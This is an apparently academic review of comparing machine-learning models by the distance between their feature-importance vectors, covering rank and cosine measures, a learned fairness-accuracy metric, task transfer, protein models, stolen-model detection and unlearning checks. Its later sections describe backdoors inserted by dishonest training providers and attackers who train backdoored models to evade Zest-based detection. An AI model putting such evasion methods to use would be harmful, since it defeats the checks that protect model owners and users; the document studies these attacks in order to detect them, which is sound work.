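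Rankings ignore the spacing between scores, which can be the main difference between two models. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) consider a linear model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 and another with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature is 2.3 times as important as the second in one model and 1.7 times as important in the other. Measures based on ranks, signs or top features can't distinguish these models, and couldn't even if the ratios were 1.01 and 100.

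Rankings are popular partly because people use them to compare explainers, which is a different problem from comparing models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what it means for two explanations of one prediction to disagree. All but one said that importance values from different explainers can't be compared directly. They looked at the top features, their order and their signs instead. This is a good reason to ignore the spacing between values when comparing LIME with SHAP, but it doesn't apply to two models explained by SHAP with the same settings.

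*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) recommends rank measures for tabular data because users usually see the features as a sorted list. That reason makes sense for judging whether two explanations would look alike to a reader, but it is weaker for judging whether two models work alike, because the models' outputs depend on magnitudes that the sorted list leaves out.

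Ordinary rank correlations also give a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as a swap at the top. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by weighting each swap. The paper compares local explanations of a single network, but the same distance works for vectors from different models. The method takes the absolute values of the scores in each vector and divides them by their sum, which removes sign and overall size. A feature's weight is the product of its scores in the two vectors, and each pair of features in opposite order adds the product of their weights to the distance. E's swap of income and debt adds 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. If a model swapped A's scores for debt and account age, that would add 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, 36 times less. C is still at distance zero from A, because no pair changes order.

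Top-*k* overlap goes further and ignores everything below a cutoff. Write $T_k(x)$ for the *k* features with the largest absolute scores. The overlap is

$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(y)|}{k}$$

A variant called Jaccard similarity divides by the number of distinct features across both lists instead of by *k*. The result depends heavily on the cutoff *k*. E has no overlap with A at *k* = 1, but all five models overlap completely at *k* = 2 because income and debt are always the top two features. *MCIR* notes that the full rankings can still disagree when the overlap is high, if the models order the lower features differently.

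The overlap expected by chance also depends on *k*. Two random lists of *k* features out of *d* share *k*/*d* of their features on average. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features in their experiments with data on criminal defendants, so random lists would overlap by 71% on average and always by at least 60%. For the top 50 of Bensmail's 1,000 genes, the chance level is 5%. An overlap of 70% would therefore be close to chance for the defendant data but far above it for the genes.

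Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap between two rankings at every depth, from the top feature alone to the whole list, so it doesn't depend on a single cutoff. Shallow depths get more weight. With the weights used in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, E's similarity to A is 0.67, and a model with A's ranking but the bottom two features swapped would score 0.89.

Sign agreement, as Krishna and colleagues define it, is the share of the top *k* features that both lists include with the same sign:

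$$\frac{|\{\,i \in T_k(x) \cap T_k(y) : \operatorname{sign}(x_i) = \operatorname{sign}(y_i)\,\}|}{k}$$

When all three features are compared, D agrees with A on two, and the other models agree on all three. The size of the scores affects the measure only by determining which features are in the top *k*.

| Similarity or distance to A | B | C | D | E | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.42 | whether the models differ in overall size or in proportions |
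| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.80 | overall size |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.29 | overall size, added constants |
| Spearman, ranked by size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | sign, spacing |
| Kendall, ranked by size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | sign, spacing |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | sign, spacing, all lower features |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the same, and the order of the top two |
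| Sign agreement, all features | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | size, order |

Distance measures disagree in a similar way on real importance vectors. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared repeated SHAP runs on the same model and applicant, and counted how often two runs differed by more than a threshold derived from random vectors or rankings. On the loan dataset Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons over the threshold rounded to 0% for Euclidean distance, but was between 10% and 65% for the top three features, depending on the model and the sampling method. This is probably because many scores were nearly tied, so small changes in value reordered them. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one threshold comes from random vectors and the other from random rankings. However, the most important feature, which can be compared without a threshold, differed in 43% of the comparisons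 for a neural network on this dataset.

Neither kind of measure is generally more sensitive than the other. *Faking feature importance* (2022) describes cosine similarity as more robust than rank-based measures to small changes in scores, which can cause large changes in rank. But a ranking can also stay the same when the scores change a lot, as C shows. When two features have almost equal scores, their order carries little information, so the gap between their scores matters when interpreting a swap.

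### When similarity scores mislead

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the vectors. If all scores are unsigned, the similarity can't be negative, because every product in its numerator is at least zero. Unrelated models can then look similar: if the scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, two vectors with many features would have a similarity of about 0.75. Unsigned scores also hide reversals. When Bensmail trained neural networks with different random seeds, most of their importance vectors pointed in one direction, but a minority pointed the opposite way. Taking absolute values would have made the two groups look alike.

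Cosine similarity is unstable for vectors close to zero. Suppose two models ignore every feature, and sampling noise gives one the vector (0.001, 0, 0) and the other (0, 0.001, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is 0.0014, which correctly reflects that the models are nearly the same. Their cosine similarity is 0, because dividing each vector by its length scales the noise up to length 1. The cosine is undefined for a vector of exact zeros. Checking the lengths before normalising is therefore worthwhile.

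Many shared zeros have the opposite effect and raise the measured agreement when most features are irrelevant to both models, as with genes or words. Adding 97 features with zero importance in both A and E raises their Spearman correlation from 0.5 to 0.9999 and their Pearson correlation from 0.29 to 0.80, even though the models still rank income and debt in opposite orders. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance don't change. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) deals with this in text by leaving out words that no explainer places among its top *k*, so that agreement on irrelevant words can't inflate the result.

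Correlated features cause a different problem. If a dataset contains both monthly and annual income, a difference in how much two models rely on income may appear in both scores, and Euclidean distance counts it twice. Adding a second copy of the income score to A and E raises the distance between them from 0.42 to 0.52. If one model instead uses monthly income and the other uses annual income, rank-biased overlap penalises the swap even though the features are similar, as *Faking feature importance* points out. *MCIR* reports two versions of the top-*k* measure, one that compares exact features and one that compares groups of correlated features.

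The units of the features can matter too. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarities can be arbitrary for embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns to represent items such as films. In some linear models, rescaling individual dimensions of the embeddings can change the cosine similarities without changing any prediction. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* argues in response that the problem comes from training with one measure and evaluating with another, and that it disappears for embeddings that have unit length from the start.

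That remedy doesn't work for gradients, because rescaling an input changes the direction of the vector, which normalising doesn't undo. If the scores of A and E are gradients and we express income in tens of thousands of dollars instead of thousands, both income scores become ten times as large. The cosine similarity between the models then rises from 0.80 to 0.99, although neither model's outputs have changed.

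### Weighting the features

All the measures above treat the features alike before seeing their scores. Mahalanobis distance allows some features to count more than others:

$$d_M(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top M\,(x-y)}$$

Here *M* is a square table of weights with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal entries weight the difference in each feature, and the other entries control how differences in two features combine. If the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0, the result is Euclidean distance.

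Weighting the features can change which models are close. If account age gets a weight of 4 and the other features keep a weight of 1, B is 0.35 from A and C is 0.47 from A, so B is now nearer. If account age gets a weight of 0, the distances are 0.34 for B and 0.24 for C, so C is nearer again. The distances from A to D and E stay the same because all three models have the same score for account age.

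Bellet, Habrard and Sebban explain in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013) that *M* in the original version is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For importance vectors, one would compute the covariance matrix across many models. Using its inverse reduces double counting of features whose scores rise and fall together. Suppose the scores for monthly and annual income each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ across models. If two models differ by δ on both scores, this adds 2δ²/(1 + ρ) to the squared distance. That is 2δ² when the scores are uncorrelated, but close to δ² when they are almost perfectly correlated.

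The inverse covariance has its own drawbacks. If the two models differ by δ in opposite directions on the two scores, the contribution is 2δ²/(1 − ρ), which is 20δ² at a correlation of 0.9. Noise that slightly separates the scores of two near-duplicate features can then dominate the distance. The inverse also doesn't exist unless there are more models than features, so Bensmail's 1,000 genes would require at least 1,001 models.

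One can also learn *M* from examples, an approach called metric learning. Someone supplies pairs of items that should be close and pairs that should be far apart. An algorithm then looks for an *M* that satisfies as many of these constraints as possible, usually with a penalty for complicated solutions. Bellet and colleagues call this weak supervision because the algorithm gets labels only for pairs, not for single items. They consider distances of this linear form less prone to overfitting than more flexible ones. But *M* still has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 free entries, or 105 for 14 features, so it can fit chance patterns in the examples.

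### A distance learned from fairness and accuracy

In *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (2025), Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues apply metric learning to importance vectors to help organisations choose among many models that trade accuracy against fairness in different ways. They argue that Euclidean distance between raw importance vectors is inadequate for this because it assumes that every feature is equally informative and on a comparable scale. Some features may capture an important difference between models while others add only noise. They therefore let stakeholders, the people who will use the models, define what counts as similar, and learn a distance that reflects that definition.

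The main experiment uses the Adult dataset, in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It uses 200 decision trees, trained with a method that chooses each split by a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness. A setting Θ controls the weights, from 0 (only accuracy counts) to 1 (only fairness counts). The accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing gets 0.5. The fairness measure, strong demographic parity, is highest when a model treats groups alike. Each model's fairness score is its worst result across groups defined by race, gender and age.

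The procedure has four steps:

1. Place each tree in a plane with fairness on one axis and AUC on the other, and measure the Euclidean distance between every two trees.
2. Label pairs closer than 0.05 as similar and pairs further apart than 0.2 as dissimilar. If one kind is more common, drop some of those pairs at random until the numbers are equal.
3. Use an algorithm called Information-Theoretic Metric Learning to find an *M* that makes the SHAP vectors of similar pairs close and those of dissimilar pairs distant, while staying near plain Euclidean distance.
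4. Transform the SHAP vectors so that Euclidean distance between them equals the learned distance, and sort them into clusters with *k*-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres.

The trees fell into five clusters:

| Cluster | Trees | AUC | Fairness | Variance of importance scores (millionths) | Features with high importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0.549 | 0.962 | 16 | none |
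| 1 | 36 | 0.765 | 0.798 | 27 | capital gains, education |
| 2 | 36 | 0.889 | 0.461 | 86 | marital status, family relationship |
| 3 | 15 | 0.894 | 0.338 | 308 | marital status, family relationship |
| 4 | 54 | 0.896 | 0.195 | 112 | relationship, marital status, capital gains; also gender and age |

In the table, moving from cluster 4 to cluster 2 more than doubles the fairness score and lowers AUC by less than 0.01. The trees in cluster 0 are almost perfectly fair but almost useless for prediction, because they give nearly everyone the same output.

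Kitharidis and colleagues describe clusters 0 and 1 as stable strategies because their importance scores vary so little. This is doubtful for cluster 0, because its SHAP scores are all close to zero and so their variance has to be small, even if the trees divide importance among the features in different proportions. Its trees also differ more in performance than those of any other cluster. The standard deviation of their AUC is 0.082, compared with 0.001 in cluster 4, even though cluster 4's importance scores have seven times the variance.

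The number of clusters is also less certain than the table suggests. Kitharidis and colleagues tried every number from 3 to 20 and scored each with four standard indices of how compact and well separated the clusters are. The silhouette score and the Davies–Bouldin index were best at 3 clusters, the Dunn index at 5, and the Calinski–Harabasz index at 20. The researchers then put the four indices on a common scale and added them up, which gave 1.57 for 5 clusters and 0.71 for 3. Five clusters had the highest total largely because of their Dunn index of 0.175, against 0.042 for 3 clusters, and Kitharidis and colleagues describe this index as highly sensitive to outliers. With other datasets, protected attributes or training methods, the same procedure gave between 3 and 7 clusters.

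The trees may not form distinct groups. They differ mainly in Θ, which can vary smoothly, and *k*-means will divide even a continuous path into clusters. Bensmail looks at how the silhouette score changes with the number of clusters and takes a clear peak inside the range tested as a sign of real groups. Here the score was highest at 3, the smallest number tried. The value of 0.82 suggests that some trees are bunched together, but it doesn't support five types in particular.

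### Why the separation is partly circular

To show that the learned distance helps, Kitharidis and colleagues made five clusters from the raw SHAP vectors and five from the transformed ones, and plotted both sets in the plane of fairness and AUC. The transformed clusters overlap less, but the training pairs came from this same plane. The algorithm was trained to find a distance under which trees that are close in the plane have close importance vectors, and the plot shows that it partly succeeded on the trees it learned from. Kitharidis and colleagues report no test on held-out trees, so the result is similar to a classifier's accuracy on its own training data.

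The result is some evidence that the SHAP vectors contain information about fairness and accuracy, because *M* can only stretch, shrink and combine the importance scores. Without that information, an *M* with relatively few entries would be unlikely to arrange 200 trees by both. But the test is weak, because raising Θ changes which features a tree uses as well as its fairness and AUC. Almost anything that varies with Θ will therefore correlate with a tree's position in the plane. The experiment can't show whether the distance would work for models that reached the same fairness in another way.

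The training pairs also provide little information about some of the cluster boundaries. In the plane, the average positions of clusters 2 and 3 are 0.12 apart, and those of clusters 3 and 4 are 0.14 apart. Both distances fall between the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2, so a typical pair of trees from clusters 2 and 3, or from clusters 3 and 4, counted as neither similar nor dissimilar, and the algorithm learned nothing from it. These boundaries depend on *k*-means and the choice of five clusters as much as on any stakeholder's view of similarity.

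A better test would be to learn *M* from half of the trees and check whether it predicts differences in fairness and AUC among the rest better than raw Euclidean distance does. A harder test would be to learn *M* from the trees and apply it to the fair logistic regressions that Kitharidis and colleagues also trained on the Adult data.

Even a distance that passed these tests would have a drawback. Kitharidis and colleagues cluster importance vectors, rather than just fairness and AUC, to show how different models achieve their results. But the more closely the learned distance reproduces the plane of fairness and AUC, the less it adds to what the plane already shows. Suppose two trees have the same fairness and AUC, but one relies on marital status and the other on occupation. Step 2 labels them similar, and step 3 then adjusts the distance to bring their importance vectors closer together,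 even though an employer or regulator might care about which feature each tree relies on.

The argument that a distance should reflect stakeholders' priorities doesn't depend on learning the distance from outcomes. Plain Euclidean distance treats all features as equally important, which is also a judgement. A regulator who is mainly worried about gender could give that feature a weight of 4 by hand, as in the account-age example. Since this distance would be set without using fairness or accuracy, clusters that separated in the fairness-accuracy plane would be evidence of a link between importance and outcomes.

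## What closeness has been shown to track

Kitharidis and colleagues fitted their distance to fairness and accuracy, so it reflects both, as expected. Other researchers have built importance spaces without using any outcome, then compared the distances with independently known relationships, such as which vision tasks help one another, which proteins bind the same compounds, or which models are copies. The distances agreed with these relationships in most cases, but it is hard to tell why, because models with close importance vectors often also share training data, an architecture or starting weights.

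### Vision tasks that help one another

A network trained on one task can be a good starting point for another. For example, a network that estimates depth may have learned features that also help to find the edges of objects, so an engineer can keep its early layers and train only the rest. The Taskonomy project trained networks for many vision tasks, then trained the possible transfers between them and recorded how well each one worked, which took thousands of hours of processor time. In 2019, Song and colleagues tried to predict these results from importance maps. Their method took about 20 hours for 20 networks.

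All 20 networks came from Taskonomy. Each has an encoder, which turns a photograph into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into an answer. The encoders all had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain why some of their maps were more alike than others. Song and colleagues computed maps for about 1,000 photographs and defined the distance between models *i* and *j* as

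$$d(m_i, m_j) = \frac{N}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \cos(A_k^i, A_k^j)}$$

where *N* is the number of photographs and $A_k^i$ is model *i*'s map for photograph *k*. In other words, the distance is one divided by the average cosine similarity. It is 1 for identical maps, 2 if the average similarity is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.1. The formula works only when the average is positive. With signed scores the average could be −0.1, which would give a distance of −10 and make two dissimilar models look closer than identical ones. Ranking models by the average similarity itself would avoid this.

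For each task, Song and colleagues took the five networks that had transferred best to it in Taskonomy and checked how many of the closest networks in importance space were among them. Across tasks, about 85% of the three closest networks were among those five. For this result, they used photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and the explainer ε-LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

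Picking networks at random would be right 26% of the time (5 of the 19 others). But some networks are good starting points for almost every task, so recommending the same few each time would also beat 26%, without any measure of distance. Across all targets, the network for 3D edges had an average rank of 5.4 as a starting point, while the one for vanishing points had an average rank of 14.2. A distance also has to be the same in both directions, while transfer may work well from one task to another and badly in reverse. Song and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because only the order of the candidates for each target matters.

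They also compared the maps with SVCCA, which measures how strongly two networks' internal representations are correlated. Across the 20 networks, the two sets of similarities had a Pearson correlation of 0.939 and a Spearman correlation of 0.660. A few pairs with very high values on both measures could produce this gap, because they raise Pearson much more than Spearman. The 20 perfect matches between each network and itself would have had this effect if the calculation included them. The Spearman figure is therefore the safer guide to whether the two measures rank pairs of different networks alike. Some agreement is expected because the maps explain the same representations that SVCCA compares.

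The choice of explainer affected the results. Saliency maps predicted transfer less well than ε-LRP or the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value. They also split the two-dimensional tasks, such as edge detection, into two groups, although these tasks form one group in Taskonomy's results. The photographs mattered less. The task groups hardly changed between 100 and 2,000 photographs, and using photographs from two outside collections predicted the transfers better than using Taskonomy's own. Song and colleagues suggest that richer textures make the maps more distinctive, but they didn't test this.

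They then mapped 18 networks from other sources. Ten image classifiers with different architectures were near one another, and so were four networks that fill in missing parts of photographs. These groupings are weak evidence that the maps reflect the task, because the ten classifiers had also learned from the same photographs and the four others had the same architecture. Architecture clearly mattered among the classifiers, since ResNet50 was closer to two larger ResNets than to networks of other designs. A network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs provides better evidence for the role of the task, because its nearest neighbour was Taskonomy's network for the same task. But this is only one case, and Song and colleagues had no measured transfers for any of the 18 networks.

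A later test gave less favourable results. *ModelGiF* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author, compared several distances on 17 of the Taskonomy networks. The table gives each distance's Spearman correlation with the measured transfer results.

| Distance | Correlation with transfer results |
|---|---|
| Zest (LIME weights) | 0.359 |
| Importance maps, saliency | 0.619 |
| Importance maps, ε-LRP | 0.682 |
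| Importance maps, DeepLIFT | 0.685 |
| Similarity of internal representations (RSA) | 0.777 |
| ModelGiF | 0.835 |

Saliency again did worse than the other map methods. In 2019 the map methods had matched or beaten SVCCA, a measure of internal representations, but here a different measure of that kind beat all of them. Zest may have scored low because it doesn't suit the problem. Its designers tested it on classifiers, and these encoders don't output class labels.

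ModelGiF is closely related to integrated gradients. Both add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline (here an all-zero image) to a reference image. Integrated gradients uses only the final total, while ModelGiF uses cosine distance to compare two models' running totals at many points along the line, and repeats this for up to 1,000 reference images. ModelGiF did better than integrated gradients in most of the tests, so the additional points seem to add useful information. The correlation was nearly the same (0.830 to 0.835) whether the reference images were ordinary photographs, mixtures of two photographs or images altered to mislead a network.

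Together, the two papers make a good case that importance distance contains information about which vision tasks are related. They are less independent than they look, because they share a lead author and a family of networks, and the second tests that author's new method against older ones.

### Models of 218 proteins

Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath (2021), in *Feature importance correlation from machine learning indicates functional relationships between proteins*, applied the idea to drug discovery. For each of 218 human proteins, they trained a random forest to distinguish compounds that act on the protein from compounds with no known biological activity. All the forests used the same 1,024 yes-or-no features, which record structural patterns in a molecule. The researchers computed each feature's Gini importance in each forest, then correlated these scores between every pair of forests.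 Accuracy averaged 96%, with the active and inactive classes weighted equally.

Most forests had little in common. The median correlation was 0.11 by Pearson and 0.43 by Spearman. To see what the higher values meant, Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath counted how many known active compounds each pair of proteins shared:

| Active compounds in common | Pairs of proteins |
|---|---|
| None | 22,008 |
| 1 | 452 |
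| 2 to 10 | 527 |
| More than 10 | 666 |

The average correlation rose with the number of shared compounds. For example, the forest for one serotonin receptor had correlations of at least 0.90 with the forests for several dopamine receptors, and the drug candidate zicronapine acts on both kinds of receptor.

This would be expected if importance vectors capture how proteins bind compounds. However, a compound that acts on two proteins can also be a training example for both forests, and forests that learn from many of the same examples will tend to rely on the same features. One pair of proteins shared 2,191 active compounds, although no protein had more than 3,541. Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath describe the importance scores as a signature of the data set, which seems right.

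Comparing the data sets directly could show how much the forests add. One would count how often each structural pattern occurs among each protein's active compounds, then correlate these frequencies between proteins. If the same pairs of proteins turned out to be similar, the forests would be an indirect measure of the similarity of their training data.

Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath also trained every forest on the same 1,000 inactive compounds, which is sensible because it gives the forests a common reference point. But the smallest data set had only about 47 active compounds for training, out of 62, so more than 95% of that forest's training examples were also in every other forest's training data. Patterns that are rare in these shared compounds offer few useful splits, so many forests will rank the same patterns near the bottom. This may partly explain why the median Spearman correlation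 is so much higher than the median Pearson correlation. It doesn't explain why the correlation rises with the number of shared active compounds, since every pair of forests shares the inactive ones.

Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath also claim, more surprisingly, that importance correlation reveals functional relationships that don't depend on shared compounds. For each pair of proteins, they computed the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of annotations in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. The average importance correlation rose with this similarity and was highest at a similarity of about 0.75.

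The trend could depend on shared compounds, because it includes the 1,645 pairs that have some. Closely related receptors are likely to have both similar annotations and shared compounds. A better test would be to look for the same trend among the 22,008 pairs with no compounds in common. Even in those pairs, the two proteins might have different compounds with similar structures, which could contribute to the trend because the features describe structure.

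The paper supports the claim with examples of proteins from different classes that share no active compounds but have strongly correlated forests. The highest correlation it lists, a Pearson coefficient of 0.77, is between the forests for cystinyl aminopeptidase, an enzyme, and estrogen receptor beta. The two proteins share only five annotations, including general ones such as "protein binding". Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath point out that both proteins help break down hormones such as vasopressin and are active in pregnancy. This connection may be real, but they looked for it after picking out an extreme pair from more than 23,000, and many pairs of human proteins probably have some connection of this kind.

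The Spearman correlation for the same pair is 0.37, which is lower than for a typical pair in the study. The two coefficients can disagree like this when both models rely heavily on the same one or two features and rank the rest differently. If two models have the scores (10, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 4, 3, 2, 1), their Pearson correlation is 0.8 and their Spearman correlation is 0. The Spearman correlation can also be the higher of the two, as it is for an enzyme that processes cholesterol and the cannabinoid CB1 receptor (Pearson 0.36, Spearman 0.69). Whether a pair of proteins looks unexpectedly similar therefore depends on the coefficient. The two pairs with the next-highest Pearson correlations in the list are also slightly below the median Spearman correlation (0.41).

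### Copied models

*A Zest of LIME* (2022) introduced the Zest distance to detect stolen models and to check whether a model had "unlearned" some of its training data. A thief can take a model's weights and train them further, or train a new model to imitate the original's outputs. The owner usually has no access to the suspect model's weights but can send it inputs and record its outputs, which is all Zest needs.

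According to *Bad Citrus* (Severi, 2022), Zest by default queries each model 128,000 times, using 1,000 altered versions of each of 128 reference images. It computes its LIME weights from the model's outputs.

The owner then has to decide how small a distance is suspicious. The rule in the published code, *Zest-Model-Distance*, is to train at least five pairs of models independently, with the same data and architectures as the two models in question, and treat the suspect and the original as related if their distance is below the average for those pairs. This cutoff seems too high, because many independent pairs will also fall below their own average unless their distances are almost the same. If the distances are spread symmetrically around the average, about half will. A safer cutoff would be below the distances of nearly all the independent pairs. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property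 Protection* (2023) notes that methods of this kind are generally sensitive to the threshold.

Later measurements show a clear gap between copies and independent models. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, applied Zest to models that recognise dog breeds and flower species:

| Average Zest distance from the original | Dog breeds | Flower species |
|---|---|---|
| Reused models | 0.095 | 0.072 |
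| Independent models | 0.177 | 0.161 |
| Independent models, after an attack | 0.114 | 0.098 |

Without an attack, reused models were about half as far from the original as independent ones were. These are averages, so they don't show how often the two groups overlap.

The last row shows that a dishonest developer can make unrelated models look close in order to claim that another company's model is a copy of their own. Owners normally choose the reference images and register them in advance. The dishonest developer takes ordinary images and changes each one slightly so that their own model classifies it correctly with very high confidence. Independent models also classify these easier images with high confidence, so the models respond alike and the distance between them falls.

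Shao and colleagues conclude that the attack makes independent models about as close as reused ones. This slightly overstates the result for Zest, because the independent models were still 20% further away than the reused ones for dogs and 36% further for flowers. But a threshold halfway between the original averages (0.136 for dogs and about 0.117 for flowers) would classify the average independent model as a copy after the attack. One defence would be to measure the distances between independent models on the same registered images. Those distances should also fall, which would show that the images are too easy.

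Shao and colleagues propose a different defence that still uses importance scores. In their FIT-LIME method, the owner chooses a pattern of +1s and −1s in advance and adjusts the images until the original model's importance scores match it. A suspect counts as a copy if its scores on those images also match the pattern. An independent model might classify the images easily, but it is unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary pattern. In their experiments, FIT-LIME and a related method based on output distances identified every reused model, flagged no independent models, and rejected every false claim.

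*ModelGiF* also reports tests of detecting stolen models on two image datasets. The thefts included retraining some or all of a model's layers, removing some of its weights, and training a new model on its answers. In every test, every stolen model was closer to the original than every unrelated model was. The hardest copies to detect were trained on the original's answers and then trained further to evade detection. On one of the datasets, an older method that uses deliberately misleading images was barely better than chance at recognising these copies. However, ModelGiF needs gradients from the suspect model, which a company that sells access to a model doesn't normally provide.

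The benchmarks may have been too easy, as *ModelGiF* acknowledges. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the unrelated models in such benchmarks may have learned from different data than the original. A distance that only reflected training data would then separate copies from unrelated models without detecting copying. It also finds that a much simpler comparison of two models' answers does about as well as the published methods. Owners will find it difficult to tell a copy from a similar model that a competitor trained independently on the same public data. Benchmarks need many of these independently trained models to show how often a method would wrongly flag them as copies.

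When language models' weights are public, one can also use them to trace copying. The Spanner distance summarises each attention layer and each feed-forward layer separately, then measures the angle between the two models' sets of summaries. Because Ritch's distance ignores reorderings, a thief can't hide the origin of a copy by reordering its weights. Importance distances are more useful when the weights are secret.

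### Checking whether a model has forgotten data

People sometimes ask a company to remove their data from a trained model. The reliable method is to train a new model without the data, but this is expensive, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing model instead. The Zest paper proposed using the distance between models to check whether the removal worked, and *ModelGiF* repeated the idea with its own distance.

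The *ModelGiF* experiment began with a reference classifier and 128 of its training images to remove. It compared this classifier with three others:

- one trained on all the data from different starting weights
- one trained from scratch without the 128 images
- one that an approximate method had adjusted to forget them

The 128 images also served as the reference images for the distance. The classifier that had never seen them was further from the reference classifier than the one trained on all the data was. This makes sense because networks tend to respond differently to images they have trained on. The adjusted classifier was much closer to the reference classifier than either of the others, and *ModelGiF* takes this as a sign that the approximate method doesn't remove data thoroughly.

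That conclusion doesn't follow from the distance alone. The adjusted classifier started from the reference classifier's weights, so the two would probably have been close even if the method had removed all traces of the 128 images. A better test would be to give the reference classifier the same amount of further training without trying to remove anything, and check whether its distance from the original was any smaller.

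A more basic objection is that different datasets can produce the same model, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues, two of whom helped design Zest, show. A model trained on certain data can therefore be identical to one trained without them, and no distance between the two models could reveal that the data were used. They conclude that a company can demonstrate unlearning only by letting outsiders audit its unlearning procedure.

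### Tampered training

The most convincing practical use of Zest so far is detecting backdoors in outsourced training. Companies often pay cloud providers to train their models, and a dishonest provider could insert a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the same training job to several providers and comparing the results.

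In the main experiments, 16 servers received the same partly trained model and trained it for about five more passes through the data. Eight servers were honest, and each of the other eight inserted a different backdoor. The client, who doesn't know which are which, proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the Zest distance between every two returned models. With 16 models there are 120 distances.
2. Work out how many distances should be between honest servers. If at least eight servers are honest, there are at least 28.
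3. Sort all the distances and find the 28 consecutive ones that vary least. These should be the distances between honest servers, because honest models differ only through random variation in training.
4. For each server, test whether it has enough distances that match this group. If not, treat it as dishonest.

Jia and colleagues repeated this 15 times with different datasets and settings. The method misjudged one of the 240 servers, classifying an honest server as dishonest. It also correctly judged five servers that trained a language model to sort news articles by topic.

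The researchers then tested their method against attackers who knew that the client was using Zest and, in some cases, which reference images it used. The attackers trained their own honest model, then trained the backdoored model to imitate its answers on altered versions of those images. This reduced the distance, but not to the level found between honest models. Knowing the exact reference images helped very little, perhaps because the attackers could draw similar images from the same dataset.

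This setting makes models unusually easy to compare. All the servers start from the same weights and train for a short time, so honest models don't diverge much. When the client made the training steps ten times as large, the distances between honest models varied too much for the method to find their group reliably. The standard version of the method also needs about six honest servers, and Zest works only for classification. A company comparing two finished models from unrelated training runs couldn't expect the same accuracy.

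Comparing the models' outputs or internal representations, instead of their feature importance, also separated honest from dishonest servers. Measuring the distance between the models' weights worked too, except when the attackers used very small training steps. Jia and colleagues prefer Zest because an attacker has to match an honest model on many altered versions of each reference image, while a comparison of outputs covers only the images themselves.

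### Which results concern behaviour on new inputs

These studies show that close importance vectors can indicate several things. Few of the studies measured whether models with close vectors give the same outputs on inputs outside the reference set.

| What closeness tracked | Evidence | What else could explain it | Did the study compare outputs on new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | Taskonomy networks | Some networks are good starting points for most tasks | No |
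| Shared training data | Protein models | Similar binding, which is the intended explanation | No |
| Architecture family | ResNets; CIFAR-10 classifiers | Little, when task and data are the same | No |
| Copying | Zest, ModelGiF, FIT-LIME | Unrelated models may have different training data | No |
| Honest or tampered training | Zest on outsourced training | Shared starting weights make small differences visible | Partly |
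| Success of misleading inputs | Zest on CIFAR-10 classifiers | Architecture family | Yes |

The Taskonomy results show that one network's features can help with another network's task after further training. They don't show that the two networks behave alike. A depth-estimation network and an edge-detection network may each have features that are very useful for the other's task, even though they produce different kinds of output.

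A copy made by changing a model only slightly will behave like the original on most inputs and will usually have a similar importance vector. Inferring similar behaviour from similar importance vectors is much less reliable. Shao and colleagues' easy images brought the importance vectors of independent models closer together without changing the models, which still differed as much as before on other inputs.

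The backdoor study comes nearer to testing new inputs. The client doesn't know the triggers, so it measures the Zest distance on images without them. The distance still separated models that react to a trigger from models that don't, so it detected a sign of different behaviour on images outside the reference set. But it didn't measure how large the difference in behaviour was. For one kind of backdoor, Jia and colleagues varied how often the trigger worked and found no strong correlation with the distance from honest models. In other tests, the partly trained model sent to the servers already contained a backdoor. Honest servers then returned models that were close to one another, and the method correctly classified the servers as honest. The closeness reflected their shared training procedure and didn't show whether the resulting models were safe.

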